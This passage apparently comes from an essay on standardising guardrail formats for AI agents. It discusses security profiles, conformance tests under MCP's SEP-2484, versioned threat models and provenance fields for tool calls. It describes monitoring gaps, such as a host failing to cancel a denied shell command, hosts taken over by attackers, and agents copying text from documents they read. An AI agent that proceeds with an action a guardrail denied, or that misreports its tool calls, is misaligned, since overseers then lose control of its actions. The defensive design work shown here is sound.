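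**A security profile** makes some of a standard's optional parts mandatory for a particular use. The OpenID Foundation's FAPI 2.0 profile does this with OAuth for banking and other sensitive services. It requires DPoP or a comparable method, so banks and their partners can stop using bearer tokens before other OAuth users do. A guardrail profile could similarly require hosts to fail closed and report every tool call. The drawback is that a vendor may have to satisfy different profiles for banks, hospitals and software developers.

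**Regular use** keeps an extension point working. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170, 2021), Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly argue that developers can rely on a protocol's ability to change only if they use it. One of their examples is the TLS field that identifies the website a client is connecting to. Its designers allowed for several types of name, but engineers standardised only the domain name. Software now handles the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up adding another type.

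The verdict field in a guardrail format could end up the same way. Browsers use GREASE to prevent this in TLS, but an engine can't safely send a meaningless verdict in live use, because a faulty host might allow a dangerous action. Engines could instead send unknown verdicts to hosts in a test environment, where tool calls have no effect. In live use, they could add a meaningless directive to an "allow" verdict, and hosts could add meaningless optional fields to events. These tests work best before a format spreads, because afterwards they mostly reveal faults that somebody else has to fix.

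Conformance tests can make such exercises compulsory. Under SEP-2484, the Model Context Protocol project can't finalise a proposal that changes visible behaviour in the core protocol until a test for it exists. A separate file lists every mandatory or recommended behaviour in the proposal, with a test or a reason for not having one. An official SDK must pass all the tests to reach the top tier and 80% of them to reach the tier below.

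The rule doesn't apply to proposals finalised before it took effect, and it requires no security tests beyond what a proposal itself demands. A test suite based on AARTS wouldn't have caught the quarantine failure, because the text has no instruction about unknown verdicts. Writing the tests might still have revealed the gap, since somebody would have had to decide on the correct response.

SEP-2484 also lets authors leave out behaviour that the other side of a connection can't observe. This could include a guardrail's most important behaviour, which is stopping a denied action. When a coding agent's host receives a denial, no message proves that it cancelled the shell command. A useful test would have the agent try to delete a file, return a denial to the host, and then check whether the file still exists.

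**Expiry dates** help when each company is waiting for the others to move first, as the browser makers' shared date for dropping TLS 1.0 did. A guardrail standard could announce that badges for version 1 expire after three years. Making the software stop working on that date would be risky, because an agent that nobody maintains might then keep running without its guardrail. A fixed date can also arrive before anyone has a better design, so vendors would pay for new reviews that improve nothing.

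**A versioned threat model** is the only one of these methods that deals directly with trust. AARTS already has an appendix that catalogues threats and links them to interception points and conformance levels. The maintainers could also number each assumption, for example "T3: the host reports every tool call accurately", and list the requirements that depend on it. If researchers showed that attackers often take over hosts, the maintainers would know which requirements to review, and a buyer could ask for a product that doesn't rely on T3.

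This could also fix MCP's exception for urgent risks. Strong evidence against a numbered assumption could trigger a fast review even without an advisory for a particular product. But someone would have to judge that evidence, and the companies best placed to do so often sell products built on the assumption. Deployed software also won't change until hosts and guardrails implement the requirements that follow from a new threat model.

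### Adding the source of a text

The methods work better together. Suppose the maintainers of a widely used format want hosts to report which documents influenced each tool call. They could introduce the change gradually:

1. Add an optional field, in which a host that supports it writes "unknown" when it can't trace a source. A guardrail can then distinguish an email with no outside influence from one that nobody tracked.
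2. Publish a test in which an agent reads a marked document and copies a sentence from it into an email. A host passes only if it names the document.
3. Create a profile that requires the field for agents with access to payments or confidential data.
4. Announce a date after which every new conformance badge requires the field.

The profile gives the first hosts a reason to do the work, because they can sell to cautious buyers before other hosts catch up. The shared date then applies to companies that would otherwise wait.

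The test covers only the easy case. If an agent reads ten documents and writes a sentence in its own words, the host may not be able to tell which documents influenced it. The host could name all ten, which would make a guardrail block many harmless emails, or keep reporting "unknown". If most hosts reported "unknown", the maintainers would have to withhold badges from much of the market or accept a field that carries little information.
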